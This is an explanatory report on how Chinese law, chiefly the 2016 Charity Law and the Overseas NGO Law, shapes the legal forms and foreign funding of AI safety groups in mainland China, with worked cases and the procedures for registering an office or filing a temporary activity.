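# Legal and funding constraints on AI safety groups in mainland China

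## The organisations and the rules they work under

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Such harms include people using a model to make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, and humans losing control of a very capable system. In mainland China, universities, state research institutes and AI companies do much of this work, but a few groups work outside government and the large developers. Like other nonprofits, these groups need a legal form and funding, and the law governing both puts domestic nonprofits under the civil affairs authorities and foreign ones under the police.

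Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that Brian Tse founded and runs, is a fair example of such a group. The first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1* (2023), described its work as giving expert advice on AI safety and governance, supporting AI safety communities in China, and promoting international cooperation. By 2026 the newsletter's archive, *AI Safety in China*, also covered a platform that monitors the risks of the most capable models, an annual report on AI safety in China, and a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. One of Concordia AI's staff wrote in a forum thread, *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions*, that the group had run the first lecture series in China on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A staff profile from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Kwan Yee Ng*, also lists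 work with the United Nations, the global AI safety summits and Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries.

Most of these activities need people abroad. Speakers in the lecture series included Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Max Tegmark. Experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind spoke at a forum that Concordia AI co-hosted in June 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI among its contributors.

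Contact of this kind has also changed Chinese institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how this happened, using dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese documents. Chinese scientists signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023, and the Chinese government joined the British safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Some of the country's best-connected AI experts then began building a counterpart to the new British and American AI safety institutes. Few people keep such contacts going. In *China-related AI safety and governance*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours made a rough guess, now dated, that about 100 people worldwide worked full time on China–Western coordination on AI as of 2021.

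Foreign money matters because an independent group has few obvious funders at home. State money ties the group to the state, and a developer's money ties it to a firm whose models it may want to test. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which monitors the law on civic groups country by country, reports that many of China's informal nonprofits rely on foreign governments, embassies, international organisations and foundations. It is harder to establish how far this is true of AI safety groups. 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving, an American funder, and the Center on Long-Term Risk in London as places where newcomers to the field might apply for funding, but it writes mainly for readers outside China.

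### Who works on AI safety in the mainland

Concordia AI is the clearest case of a group outside the state. In 2023 it called itself an independent institution, "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups", and in *AI Safety in China #4* it counted itself among the non-governmental Chinese institutions at the Bletchley summit. By that account, its money could come from foundations, private donors or paying clients, in China or abroad, but not from any government.

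The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is much closer to government. The Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University describes it as a "new type" of research and development institution supervised by Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. Its founding dean, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and, according to his Singapore Conference on AI profile, *Yi ZENG* (2025), sits on a national committee for AI governance. Singer and colleagues compare the institute to an AI safety institute for the Beijing municipality and say that it appears to evaluate the safety of Chinese models.

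The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions that represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes. It debuted at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who announced it publicly, wrote that its founders had government support. Singer and colleagues find that claim credible, but they could not determine which part of the government supported the founders or how it is related to CnAISDA. In mid-2025 they found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff or budget. Treating it as an independent nonprofit would be a mistake, though nobody has shown that it is a government agency.

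University laboratories do much of the technical research. The PAIR Lab at Peking University has released open-source tools for training language models under safety constraints, and 80,000 Hours lists other laboratories at Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. Researchers there may choose their own problems, but they work inside state bodies. University presidents are generally Communist Party officials, as Singer and colleagues point out, and research priorities follow national ones. State institutes and universities also build laboratories together. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads a Beijing laboratory on safe AI with Peking University and Beijing Normal University, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Most policy think tanks also have some government affiliation, though 80,000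 Hours names one exception, the Intellisia Institute, which studies international relations.

Student groups are the hardest to classify. A reading group or society on a campus is normally not a separate legal entity and depends on its university's permission. The university can close it, even though the students may think of it as independent.

### The legal forms and who registers them

A founder in the mainland can choose from only a few legal forms. The table uses ICNL's classification and adds the office that an overseas NGO may open.

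| Form | What it is | Who registers it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A membership body, such as a learned society or research association | Civil affairs department |
| Social service organisation | A nonprofit that uses non-state assets to provide services | Civil affairs department |
| Foundation | A nonprofit that spends donated property on public benefit | Civil affairs department |
| Public institution | A university, research institute, hospital or similar body | The state, which founds and staffs it |
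| Company | A business, whatever its mission | Market regulator |
| Unregistered group | A group with no legal status of its own | Nobody |
| Representative office | The mainland office of an overseas NGO | Provincial police |

Chinese law classes associations, social service organisations and foundations as social organisations. According to ICNL, China had about 878,700 of them at the end of 2024, made up of roughly 489,000 social service organisations, 380,000 associations and 9,700 foundations. Before the civil affairs department will register a social organisation, its founder has usually needed a government department or approved body to agree to sponsor it as its "supervising unit".

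Many founders have failed to find one, or have not tried. Some instead registered a company with the market regulator, now the State Administration for Market Regulation. Others attached themselves to a host institution, such as a university, or operated without registering. Estimates of the number of informal groups range from a few hundred thousand to a few million, depending on what counts as one. Under measures dating from 2000, unregistered groups are illegal and the authorities can shut them down.

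Registered groups also tend to be closer to the state. ICNL reports that government agencies created or have close ties with a substantial share of the registered associations and foundations, and that informal groups are generally more independent. Groups with both legal security and independence are therefore unusual.

Public descriptions of AI safety groups do not establish their legal form. *AI Policy in China*, a talk by Concordia AI staff member Ng (2024), and *Brian TSE* (2025), SCAI's conference profile of the founder, both call Concordia AI a "social enterprise". Another profile, the Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse*, calls it a "startup". Neither term specifies a legal form, and a social enterprise can be a company or a registered nonprofit. Beijing-AISI is described as a "new type" of institution, which is a policy label that also doesn't specify a legal form. This matters because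 nonprofits and companies have different access to foreign grants.

### The two laws of 2016

That difference goes back to two laws that China's legislature passed in 2016. The Charity Law, adopted on 16 March, made it easier for registered nonprofits to raise money inside China. The Overseas NGO Law, adopted on 28 April, made it harder for any Chinese group to receive money from abroad.

Before the Charity Law, only state agencies, official charities such as the Chinese Red Cross, and one class of foundation could ask the public for donations. Most of these organisations were close to the government. The law let registered nonprofits in general apply for that right after a waiting period, which was two years in the 2016 text. It also created charitable status and called for more generous tax treatment of gifts. Online giving grew quickly in the same years. In 2018, according to ICNL, platforms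 certified by the Ministry of Civil Affairs raised more than 3.17 billion yuan (about $461 million) for 1,400 charitable organisations. Most of it came through platforms belonging to Tencent, Ant Financial and Alibaba.

AI safety groups could in principle share in this, since the law's list of charitable activities includes the promotion of education and science. But few nonprofits of any kind have charitable status. About 13,600 had it at the end of 2023, or 1.5 per cent of social organisations, and the great majority were foundations. It is also unclear from the platforms' totals whether the public would give to research on AI risk.

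The Overseas NGO Law took effect on 1 January 2017. Under it, an overseas NGO may work in the mainland, or fund Chinese groups or individuals, only through a registered representative office or a temporary activity. The law also moved authority over foreign nonprofits from the Ministry of Civil Affairs to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Foreign organisations must report their Chinese partners, their sources of funding and their projects to the police.

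The burden was greatest for small Chinese groups that were unregistered or registered as companies. ICNL says numerous foreign NGOs have confirmed that they can no longer lawfully fund or work with such groups. Besides registered social organisations, *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, also lists state organs, mass organisations and public institutions as lawful partners for a temporary activity. ICNL therefore slightly overstates the restriction when it calls registration as a social organisation the only remaining path to foreign funding. A university laboratory, for example, can take part in a foreign-funded project that would be closed to an unregistered group.

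The Chinese government defends the Overseas NGO Law partly on security grounds. Officials and state media have presented foreign-funded groups as possible threats to national security and social stability, and the law came nine months after the National Security Law of July 2015 and four months after a counter-terrorism law. The government also argues, with some justification, that foreign nonprofits had lacked a proper legal status. When the tax authorities exempted the Ford Foundation's Beijing office and others like it in 2004, the title of their ruling classed them as offices of "foreign enterprises". Even ICNL, a critic of the law, grants that it legitimised foreign nonprofits and gave them a formal channel to the government. Foreign organisations have continued to register under the law. Morgan Lewis counts 728 representative offices in March 2026, with 62 new registrations in 2025,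 the most in five years.

Critics object to which authorities hold power under the law and to how much discretion it leaves them. ICNL argues that the law turned an administrative matter into a security one, and it describes controls that go beyond the text. Chinese groups have generally had to report their international contacts, and sometimes to get approval for a visit or a donation. Those that take foreign money face close monitoring and occasional harassment. Morgan Lewis, which advises clients on compliance rather than campaigning, also finds the law vague about what supervising units must do and by when. It reports that many potential sponsors hesitate to commit because they worry about liability for a foreign nonprofit's activities. The two sides are partly describing different organisations. A large foundation with lawyers and a willing sponsor gained a legal status in 2017, while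 a small Chinese group that had lived on foreign grants may have lost its income.

It is uncertain how officials will treat AI safety groups under this system. They are more lenient with groups that deliver services or do state-endorsed work, and harsher with those that work on labour rights, legal aid or religion. By that measure, AI safety looks fairly well placed. In July 2024 a plenary meeting of the Communist Party leadership called for a system to oversee the safety of AI, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference for the first time. But the official study materials for the 2024 decision, as Ng explains, class AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside cybersecurity and biological security. This official interest makes AI safety a respectable subject for a group to work on, but it may also give the security agencies a reason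 to look closely at the group's foreign partners.

### The choices in order

A funder outside the mainland must first determine whether the Overseas NGO Law applies to it. The law is aimed at nonprofits, so it may apply differently to a foreign company than to a foundation. If it applies, the funder can open a representative office, which needs a supervising unit, or file a temporary activity of up to a year through a Chinese partner.

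A founder in the mainland first decides what form the group will take. Registering as a domestic nonprofit gives the group the clearest status, but it must find a supervising unit if it needs one. Registering as a company avoids that requirement but limits access to grants. A group can also work under a host institution's name without its own registration, but the host then has a say in what the group does and may control its money.

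A group's legal form largely determines who can fund it. Some groups will look for Chinese donors or state research funds. Others will want to keep foreign money with an organisation abroad and send it in as needed, which again raises the question of whether the Overseas NGO Law forbids the payment. Once a project is running, its staff have to decide which data, survey answers and model test results they may share with colleagues in other countries. At each step, the founder or funder also has to judge how strictly officials will apply the rule.

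## Deciding whether the Overseas NGO Law applies

Article 9 contains the central rule of the Overseas NGO Law, that an overseas NGO needs a registered office or a filed temporary activity before it works in the mainland or funds work there. The article also forbids it to commission work there without either, or to do any of these things in disguise. To find out whether this rule covers a particular plan, a funder or partner needs to answer four questions:

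1. Who is acting or paying?
2. Is that person or body an overseas NGO?
3. Does the activity take place in the mainland?
4. If it does, does Article 53, on exchanges between schools, hospitals and research bodies, exempt it?

Only the Chinese text of the law has legal force, and the usual English version differs from it in places that matter here. The Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau posted that version as *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法(英译文本)* (2018), and ChinaFile's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Activities* prints it beside the Chinese. In the English Article 9, an unregistered NGO may not fund mainland groups to carry out activities "on its behalf". The Chinese has no such phrase, so a foundation cannot escape the rule by showing that its grantee chose the project and runs it independently. In the English Article 45, the authorities "suspend" a registration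 certificate, but the Chinese verb means "revoke". Exempt bodies that break certain rules face "criminal liability" in the English Article 53 but only "legal" liability in the Chinese, which can be much milder.

The legislature has amended the law once, in November 2017, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities*. The amendment was part of a package that revised eleven laws, including the Accounting Law. *中華人民共和国海外非政府組織国内活動管理法(仮訳)*, a Japanese translation that JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, updated in March 2026, shows no later amendment.

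### Who counts as an overseas NGO

Article 2 defines an overseas NGO as a nonprofit, non-governmental social organisation lawfully established outside the mainland, and gives foundations, social groups and think tanks as examples. Yang, a vice minister of public security, presented the draft law to legislators in December 2014 on behalf of the State Council, China's cabinet. Yang said its purpose was to bring the activities of every kind of overseas NGO under legal management (Yang, 2016, *关于《中华人民共和国境外非政府组织管理法（草案）》的说明*).

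According to ICNL's *FAQ* on the law, the law's definition of an overseas NGO covers trade associations, chambers of commerce, human rights groups, and educational and cultural bodies. Qufu Normal University's *境外非政府组织境内活动管理法实施两周年* (2019), written by its security office for the campus, gives a similar explanation, with research centres and information centres as examples of think tanks. On either account, a London or Washington charity that studies AI policy is an overseas NGO. One in Hong Kong is too, because the Chinese word for "overseas", *jingwai*, literally means "outside the borders" and in legal usage includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, as ChinaFile's *FAQ* explains.

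An organisation's status in its home country usually settles whether it is a nonprofit. China Development Brief's *Practical Guide to the ONGO Law (Registration and Filing)* accepts American tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) or 501(c)(4), or registration with the Charity Commission for England and Wales, as signs of nonprofit status. It is the English version of a guide that charity law specialists at Beijing Normal University wrote a few months after the law took effect. The guide has no legal force, but it draws on seminars and the specialists' own experience of filings.

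A foreign company is not an overseas NGO, because it exists to make a profit. A foreign government's AI safety institute is not one either, because it is governmental. Peking University's *北京大学与境外非政府组织合作活动备案管理办法（试行）*, its trial rules on working with overseas NGOs, also exclude intergovernmental organisations. ChinaFile found little in the law to show whether social enterprises or agencies affiliated with the United Nations count. The law firm Pinsent Masons thinks the definition could cover foreign universities, but a state university might argue that it is governmental, and a commercial one might argue that it is for-profit. A network of volunteers abroad with no legal existence anywhere is not "lawfully established", so it falls outside the definition as written, but the text doesn't indicate how the police would treat it.

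The Overseas NGO Law applies to every overseas NGO that funds a project, including those that take no part in running it. In an example from the Beijing Normal University guide, an overseas NGO and a Chinese partner run a project together, and a second overseas NGO donates to it. The Chinese partner must file for both NGOs.

At a question session in 2016, police ministry officials reportedly said that a foreign company's foundation may not give money directly to Chinese entities for corporate social responsibility work. ChinaFile's *Are foreign NGO donations to domestic Chinese organizations subject to the Foreign* takes this from a blogger's summary, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the law's text because a corporate foundation is still a foundation. According to ChinaFile, the ministry reportedly lets foreign-owned companies registered in China donate to charity there, provided they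 do normal business and do not exist solely for NGO work. As of April 2017, the ministry had not explained what mix of business and NGO work it would accept.

### Whether the activity takes place in the mainland

The law does not define "activity". ChinaFile lists three factors mentioned by officials familiar with the law's implementation: whether the overseas NGO provides funding, whether it will publicise the event or its results, and whether foreign participants act in its name or on their own account. An event can count even if the NGO pays nothing. The law is therefore less likely to apply to a foreign researcher who gives a talk in Shanghai as a private person than to a colleague whose think tank pays for the trip and announces the talk on its website.

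ASAE's *China's Overseas NGO Law* draws a similar line by size and sensitivity in its guidance for American associations. Sending one speaker to a private technical-writing workshop hosted by a Chinese association would probably not require registration, but co-sponsoring a conference for 300 people in central Beijing probably would. This is practical advice, not based on any threshold in the law. It also assumes that the subject is not politically sensitive, and an organiser of a workshop on AI and national security could not count on that. Overseas NGOs do file for brief events. About a third of the temporary activities filed between January and November 2017 were conferences, exchanges and similar events that lasted less than a month, according to ICNL. Many overseas NGOs were still unsure whether a meeting in Beijing to discuss an existing project needed its own filing.

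Payments across the border are harder to judge. The Chinese text of Article 9 covers funding only when both the recipient and the funded activity are in the mainland. By that wording, it does not cover a grant to a Chinese researcher living in Oxford for work there, or a grant to a Beijing group for a workshop in Singapore. But ICNL warns that officials could interpret the law to cover activities abroad, such as paying for a Chinese person to attend an event overseas. ChinaFile's *Can a foreign NGO without a representative office give money to individuals* reaches a similar view from Article 22, under which project money must pass through the bank account of a representative office or a Chinese partner. On that reading, an overseas NGO cannot lawfully give a mainland resident a travel grant directly, even for a workshop outside China. However, the Chinese text of Article 22 covers only money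 received or paid out in the mainland. An NGO that buys the air ticket itself from a foreign airline therefore has a better argument that the article does not apply than one that wires the fare to the traveller's account in Beijing.

Whether the law applies depends more on when and where the work happens than on when the money is transferred. The Beijing Normal University specialists advised that an activity planned for 2017 needed a filing even if the funds had arrived in 2016, before the law took effect.

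These details raise the question of how Chinese law can bind an organisation with no presence in China. Batke (2017), in *Granting Money to an Individual under the Foreign NGO Law*, imagines a small American arts nonprofit with no office or plans in China that makes three grants a year to applicants of any nationality. Article 9 still appears to forbid it from choosing a winner whose project would take place in the mainland. Batke leaves open why such a funder should care. One answer is that the law also forbids the artist to take the money, and the Chinese police can act against the artist even if they have no power over the nonprofit.

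### The exemption for universities and research bodies

Article 53 requires overseas schools, hospitals, and research institutes or academic organisations in natural science and engineering to follow "relevant regulations of the State" in exchanges and cooperation with their mainland counterparts. The article does not expressly exempt them from the rest of the law, and ICNL says only that it suggests an exemption.

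This wording worried lawyers when the law passed. An earlier draft had mentioned only joint schools and joint teaching programmes, and the drafters widened the provision after comments from universities and others. Hogan Lovells' *China's New Law on Foreign NGOs* (2016) observed that the drafters could easily have left universities and hospitals out of the definition of an NGO. Because they had not, the law firm could not rule out that they meant to keep these bodies under the law.

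The second paragraph of the article supports reading it as a real exemption, because it makes the listed bodies liable if their activities in the mainland break Article 5, which bans profit-making, political and security-threatening activity. That would hardly need stating if the whole law applied to them anyway. Practice also supports this reading. The Beijing Normal University guide treats cooperation between foreign and Chinese universities as outside the law, and Peking University excludes such exchanges from its filing rules for overseas NGOs. The PIE News' *Foreign HEIs exempt from China's NGO law* reports that Hao Yunhong, a senior official in the police ministry's NGO office, told European businesses before the law took effect that foreign universities could recruit students in China without complying with it. He said this was because education ministry rules governed recruitment.

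The exemption depends on what kind of institution each party is. According to ChinaFile, a foreign university that sets up an exchange with a Chinese university is exempt, but one that works with a Chinese nonprofit or cultural institution is not. It is less clear whether both parties must be the same kind of institution. Hogan Lovells asked whether a foreign medical school could work with a Chinese hospital under the article. The article lists both schools and hospitals but does not specify whether they count as counterparts.

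The exemption may also depend on the subject of the work. In Chinese, the phrase "natural science and engineering" most naturally describes both the research institutes and the academic organisations. In the English translation, "academic organizations" looks like a separate category with no subject limit, so an overseas policy institute that relied on the translation could wrongly conclude that it was exempt. Neither version limits schools by subject.

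A university AI laboratory therefore has a good claim to the exemption, since it belongs to a school and its field is engineering. If a laboratory at Tsinghua and one at a foreign university exchange visitors, run experiments together and publish the results, both fit the article. An independent AI policy group in Beijing is not a school, and policy research is not natural science or engineering, so a foreign university that works with it cannot rely on the exemption. A policy institute based abroad is in an even weaker position, because Article 2 names think tanks among the bodies the law covers. Technical nonprofits fall in between. One that trains and tests language models could plausibly call itself an engineering research institute, but the law gives no criteria for what counts as one.

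Exempt projects still need permission under other rules, and universities have become cautious. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Securitizing Overseas Nonprofit Work in China* describes an intensive series of meetings and training sessions that the police ministry held in 2018 and 2019 to bring universities and research institutes into the law's framework. Universities responded with restrictive approval procedures for work with overseas nonprofits, even on small projects. At Peking University, a proposal to work with an overseas NGO needs approval from the applicant's department and then from the office responsible for the subject, with separate offices for social and natural science. These procedures would apply to a foreign foundation's grant to a university laboratory, even for highly technical research, because foundations are not on the Article 53 list.

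### What the law forbids

Article 32 is the counterpart of Article 9 for the Chinese side. It bars any organisation or individual in the mainland from accepting a commission or funding from an overseas NGO that has neither registered an office nor filed the activity, and from acting as its agent there, openly or in disguise. It makes no exception for small sums or informal groups. It covers both a student who accepts a fellowship from such an NGO and a company that accepts a research grant from one.

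Article 5 bars overseas NGOs, even those that have registered or filed, from carrying out or funding profit-making or political activities in the mainland, and from illegally carrying out or funding religious ones. It also bars them from endangering China's unity or security or harming its national interests. The law does not define any of these terms.

For AI safety groups, it is unclear what the law counts as "political". Article 3 allows overseas NGOs to work in the economy, education, science and technology, and several other fields, and research on how models fail fits easily within these. Policy work is less certain, but a policy subject does not by itself seem to make a project political. ChinaFile has found filings and offices in law and governance, international relations, labour and human rights. A comparative study of AI regulation is probably safer than a campaign to change a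 Chinese regulation, but the law does not distinguish between them.

The ban on profit-making is somewhat clearer. According to ChinaFile's *FAQ*, police ministry officials reportedly explained in 2016 that an overseas NGO may earn income in China as long as it does not distribute profits to owners or shareholders. Morgan Lewis reports that since January 2025, rules in Shanghai's Pudong district have expressly allowed overseas NGOs in the economic and technology sectors to charge "reasonable fees" for nonprofit activities they have filed. Neither source settles whether a grant to a Chinese company counts as funding a profit-making activity. A group registered as a company that spends everything on research would say that such a grant does not, but an official could look at the business licence and disagree.

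Article 21 bars overseas NGOs from soliciting donations in the mainland. They may use lawful money from abroad, interest on mainland bank deposits, and other funds lawfully obtained in the mainland. ICNL notes that the article does not expressly forbid NGOs from accepting unsolicited gifts, but in 2017 the Beijing Normal University specialists said it was undecided whether they may do so. Article 28 bars representative offices and overseas NGOs conducting temporary activities from recruiting members in the mainland unless the State Council provides otherwise. It does not on its face forbid a Chinese researcher from joining a foreign learned society on her own initiative.

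Article 20 prohibits an overseas NGO from imposing conditions that violate Chinese law on a Chinese partner or beneficiary. A funder that required its grantee to send test results abroad in breach of data export rules would violate this article even if it had filed the project correctly.

### Penalties

The police can punish the overseas NGO, the Chinese organisation and the people responsible. The penalties vary with the breach.

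| Breach | Who is liable | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without registration or filing, or after a filing has expired; funding mainland groups or people without either | Overseas NGO and the individuals directly responsible | Closure or an order to stop; confiscation; a warning, or up to 10 days' detention in serious cases (Article 46) |
| Knowingly cooperating with such an NGO, taking its money or acting as its agent | Mainland organisation or individual | The same (Article 46) |
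| Working outside the registered or filed terms; profit-making; soliciting donations; recruiting members | Representative office, overseas NGO with a filing, or Chinese partner | A warning or temporary halt; confiscation; in serious cases loss of the registration or closure of the activity (Article 45) |
| Political activity; illegally obtaining state secrets; spreading information that harms national security or interests | Overseas NGO or its office, and the individuals directly responsible | Loss of the registration or closure of the activity; up to 15 days' detention where there is no crime (Article 47) |

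These articles set no fines, but a small group can lose its whole grant to confiscation. They also punish political activity, which the law does not define, more heavily than profit-making, the other main prohibition in Article 5. Profit-making leads first to a warning or a temporary halt, while political activity leads directly to closure and possible detention.

Under Article 46, a mainland recipient can be punished only for acting knowingly, but this requirement does not apply to the overseas NGO. It could protect a student whose funder assured her that it had filed. It would be a weak defence for an organisation, because the police publish filed activities online, where the organisation could have checked.

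An overseas NGO that loses its registration, or whose activity the police shut down, may not open an office or file an activity for five years. If it has committed one of the acts in Article 47, the Ministry of Public Security may also put it on a list of unwelcome organisations, which makes the ban indefinite. ICNL says every NGO that loses its registration goes on this list, which is stricter than what Article 48 says. The authorities can order foreign individuals who break the law to leave the country, or can deport or expel them. Crimes such as subversion are prosecuted under other laws.

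An investigation can be damaging even if it doesn't lead to a penalty. Under Articles 41 and 42, the police may enter an overseas NGO's premises, question anyone connected with the matter, copy or seal documents, seize property and examine bank accounts. They can also ask a court to freeze an account. Under Article 44, the anti-money-laundering authority also supervises the accounts of mainland organisations and individuals that receive money from overseas NGOs.

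### Five cases

The first case is a US foundation that wants to make a grant to an AI safety group in Beijing. The foundation is an overseas NGO, the group will do the work in the mainland, and Article 53 does not cover foundations, so the grant is unlawful unless the foundation registers an office or a Chinese partner files the project. The group can be that partner if it is registered as a social organisation, but not if it is a company, because a Beijing police official told overseas NGOs in November 2018 that neither businesses nor individuals can be the partner. A company would have to find a university, registered nonprofit or other qualifying body to file the project and hold the money.

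An unrestricted gift to the same group is less clearly covered, because Article 9 refers to funding for activities. The Beijing Normal University specialists say donations for activities in the mainland need a filing. When ChinaFile reviewed the question, the police ministry had issued no formal written guidance on donations to Chinese nonprofits. But if a group works only in Beijing, it would be hard to argue that a general donation won't fund activities in the mainland.

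A joint paper by researchers at a foreign university and a Chinese one needs no filing, because both institutions are schools and the exemption applies. This should be as true for a paper on AI law as for one on machine learning, since the exemption does not limit the subjects that schools may work on, although Hogan Lovells raised doubts about academic work outside natural science and engineering. If an American AI safety nonprofit pays for the Chinese team's computing, that payment is funding from an overseas NGO for work in the mainland and needs its own filing. If the nonprofit only contributes a co-author who works from California, it is doubtful that it has carried out any activity in the mainland.

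The law does not clearly cover an online AI safety course that a foreign nonprofit runs from abroad. The nonprofit is an overseas NGO, but the law has no provision on online teaching, and letting a student in Wuhan join a course open to the whole world does not obviously count as activity in the mainland. The case for applying the law is stronger if the organiser does more there. Paying a teaching assistant in Shanghai is funding a person in the mainland, which Article 9 covers directly. Forming a group of mainland students, advertising on Chinese campuses or asking a student society to host weekly meetings would also look like activity in the mainland. Fees add a further problem, since Hogan Lovells could not tell whether a training programme that charges fees counts as profit-making. If a foreign university ran the course with a Chinese university, the exemption would probably cover it.

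Whether the law applies to a stipend for a mainland student depends on where she will work. If a foreign nonprofit pays her to spend the summer on AI safety research in Beijing, Articles 9 and 32 forbid the payment without a registration or filing. She cannot file the project herself because individuals cannot be Chinese partners, but her university could if it were willing. Under Article 22, the money would have to pass through an approved account. If the stipend supports three months at a research institute in Britain, the law's wording favours the funder, since the activity is abroad. ICNL and ChinaFile both still see a risk, and the student bears more of it than the funder. Paying her in Britain, after she arrives, would reduce the risk because no project money would change hands in the mainland.

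The Overseas NGO Law does not stop a foreign AI company from buying a report on Chinese AI regulation from a group in Beijing. Because the buyer is not a nonprofit, Articles 9 and 32 do not apply, and the deal is an ordinary service contract under commercial, tax and data rules. The articles do apply if the company is spending a foundation's money or buying the report on a foundation's behalf, because both cover disguised arrangements. The law would also apply to a foreign think tank that ordered the same report, since Article 9 forbids commissioning work as well as funding it. Buying a finished report that is on sale to anyone would not count as commissioning, but the law does not specify whether the police should treat a think tank's purchase as a disguised grant.

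## Registering an office or filing a temporary activity

A representative office suits an overseas NGO that wants its own staff and several projects a year, and a temporary activity suits a single project or event. The Overseas NGO Law sets these main terms for the two routes:

| | Representative office | Temporary activity |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The overseas NGO | The Chinese partner |
| Who must agree first | A supervising unit | The partner and any body that has to approve its part in the project |
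| When to apply | Within 30 days of the supervising unit's consent | At least 15 days before the start |
| What the police do | Accept or refuse within 60 days | Record the filing, with power to stop the activity |
| How long it lasts | No limit in the law | Up to a year, then a new filing |
| Bank account | The office's | The partner's |
| Reporting | A plan and a report every year | One report within 30 days of the end |

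An NGO cannot use both routes at once. A Beijing police official told overseas NGOs in November 2018 that only those without an office may file temporary activities. According to ChinaFile's *Representative Office FAQs*, the official said Beijing had returned many filings from NGOs with offices in other provinces. To work in a new province, an NGO that already has an office must add the province to that office's registered area or open a second office.

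### Opening a representative office

To qualify under Article 10, an NGO must have carried out real activities abroad for more than two years, which excludes newly founded AI safety organisations. It must also be able to bear civil liability on its own and have a charter that states purposes that benefit the public. The Beijing official said that applicants had most trouble with liability and the charter. Some had already found a supervising unit when the police noticed that their charters did not mention public benefit. The liability condition is likely to be a problem for a project that has no legal identity of its own and works under another charity's.

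The NGO then looks up its field in a Ministry of Public Security directory, which lists the bodies that may supervise each field. These include government ministries and, according to Morgan Lewis, the China Association for Science and Technology. Provinces can issue their own versions of the directory. In 2016 the ministry told foreign diplomats that an NGO working in several fields should pick a supervising unit for its main one, ChinaFile reports. An AI safety institute that tests models could reasonably start with the science association, but one that studies regulation and international agreements would have to decide whether its main field was technology, law or foreign relations.

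By 2019, several bodies missing from the 2017 directory had received approval to sponsor overseas NGOs. An overseas NGO with a provincial supervising unit can also get permission to work throughout the mainland. About 90 had done so by March 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Does my organization have to pair with a National-Level Professional Supervisory Unit*.

Once a supervising unit consents, the NGO has 30 days to apply to the provincial police. It must submit its charter, proof of its legal existence and two years of activity, proof of premises and funding, and details of its chief representative. In 2019 most organisations had to get the main foreign documents notarised, then authenticated by an authority in their home country and by a Chinese embassy or consulate. An NGO that waits for the unit's consent before starting this process could easily miss the deadline.

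Specialists at Beijing Normal University advised that the consent letter should say that the body agrees to serve as the supervising unit, not that it agrees to the establishment of the office, because only the police can authorise that.

If the police accept the application, the NGO uses its registration certificate to register for tax, obtain an official seal and open a bank account. This office has no legal personality, so the parent organisation is liable for what the office does.

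By 31 December each year, the office must send its supervising unit a plan of the next year's projects and spending, and it must send the plan to the police within ten days of the unit's approval. It must also send a report on the past year, with audited accounts, to the unit by 31 January and to the police by 31 March for an annual inspection, and publish the report online. The Beijing official said that the police assign an officer to each registered NGO and advised NGOs to describe their planned activities in as much detail as possible. Planning in such detail is hard for an AI safety group whose research depends on which models companies release during the year. The group can change its plan, but it must notify the police immediately.

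Daily administration also costs money. ChinaFile lists a Chinese accounting system, a mainland auditor, an outside agency to hire local staff, and an official receipt for every payment, even a coffee bought for a grantee. The Beijing official also described two foundations that broke the rule requiring them to use the account they had reported to the police. One paid its Chinese partners directly from headquarters, and the other kept its Beijing office's money in the chief representative's private account.

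### Why supervising units hesitate

Applications usually stall over the supervising unit. Article 40 requires the unit to give an opinion on the NGO's application and annual reports, guide and oversee the NGO's activities, and help the police investigate it. The law sets no standard for deciding whether to sponsor an NGO and no deadline for replying. As of May 2019, the police ministry had issued no guidance on how units should manage the NGOs they sponsor.

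Supervising units are cautious about sponsoring overseas NGOs partly because Article 51 makes them and their staff liable if they neglect their duties towards one, while they face no penalty for declining. A science association that sponsored a foreign AI safety institute would be accountable for work that the Party treats as a matter of national security, and would probably have few staff who could judge it. ChinaFile also heard other reasons, including a lack of capacity to oversee foreign groups and the sensitivity of some fields.

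Some NGOs succeeded because they had worked for years with the body that became their supervising unit. In other cases the local police reassured a body worried about political liability. But some NGOs were in touch with the police and still could not register, and a few thought the police did not want them. Such suspicions are hard to check because refusals leave little trace. ChinaFile knew of no application that the authorities had publicly and officially rejected. An NGO without a supervising unit cannot apply, and an NGO that does apply may hear nothing for months.

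An appeal is unlikely to help. A source told ChinaFile that NGOs may challenge a police refusal through the ordinary procedures for disputing official decisions but cannot appeal a supervising unit's decision.

### Filing a temporary activity

A temporary activity does not need a supervising unit, but it does need a Chinese partner from one of the four classes in Article 16. ChinaFile's *Temporary Activity FAQs* quotes the Beijing official's explanation of these classes. State organs are government bureaus, and mass organisations include city associations for science and technology. Public institutions must have their own registration certificate, and social organisations must have registered with the civil affairs authorities. The police keep no list of approved partners, so an overseas NGO has a much wider choice of partners than of supervising units.

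The partner submits all the paperwork through a police website, and in some provinces the police prefer not to deal with the overseas NGO at all. The filing includes:

- proof that the overseas NGO legally exists
- a written agreement between the NGO and the partner
- a form giving the activity's name, purpose, place and dates
- the budget, the sources of funds and the partner's bank details
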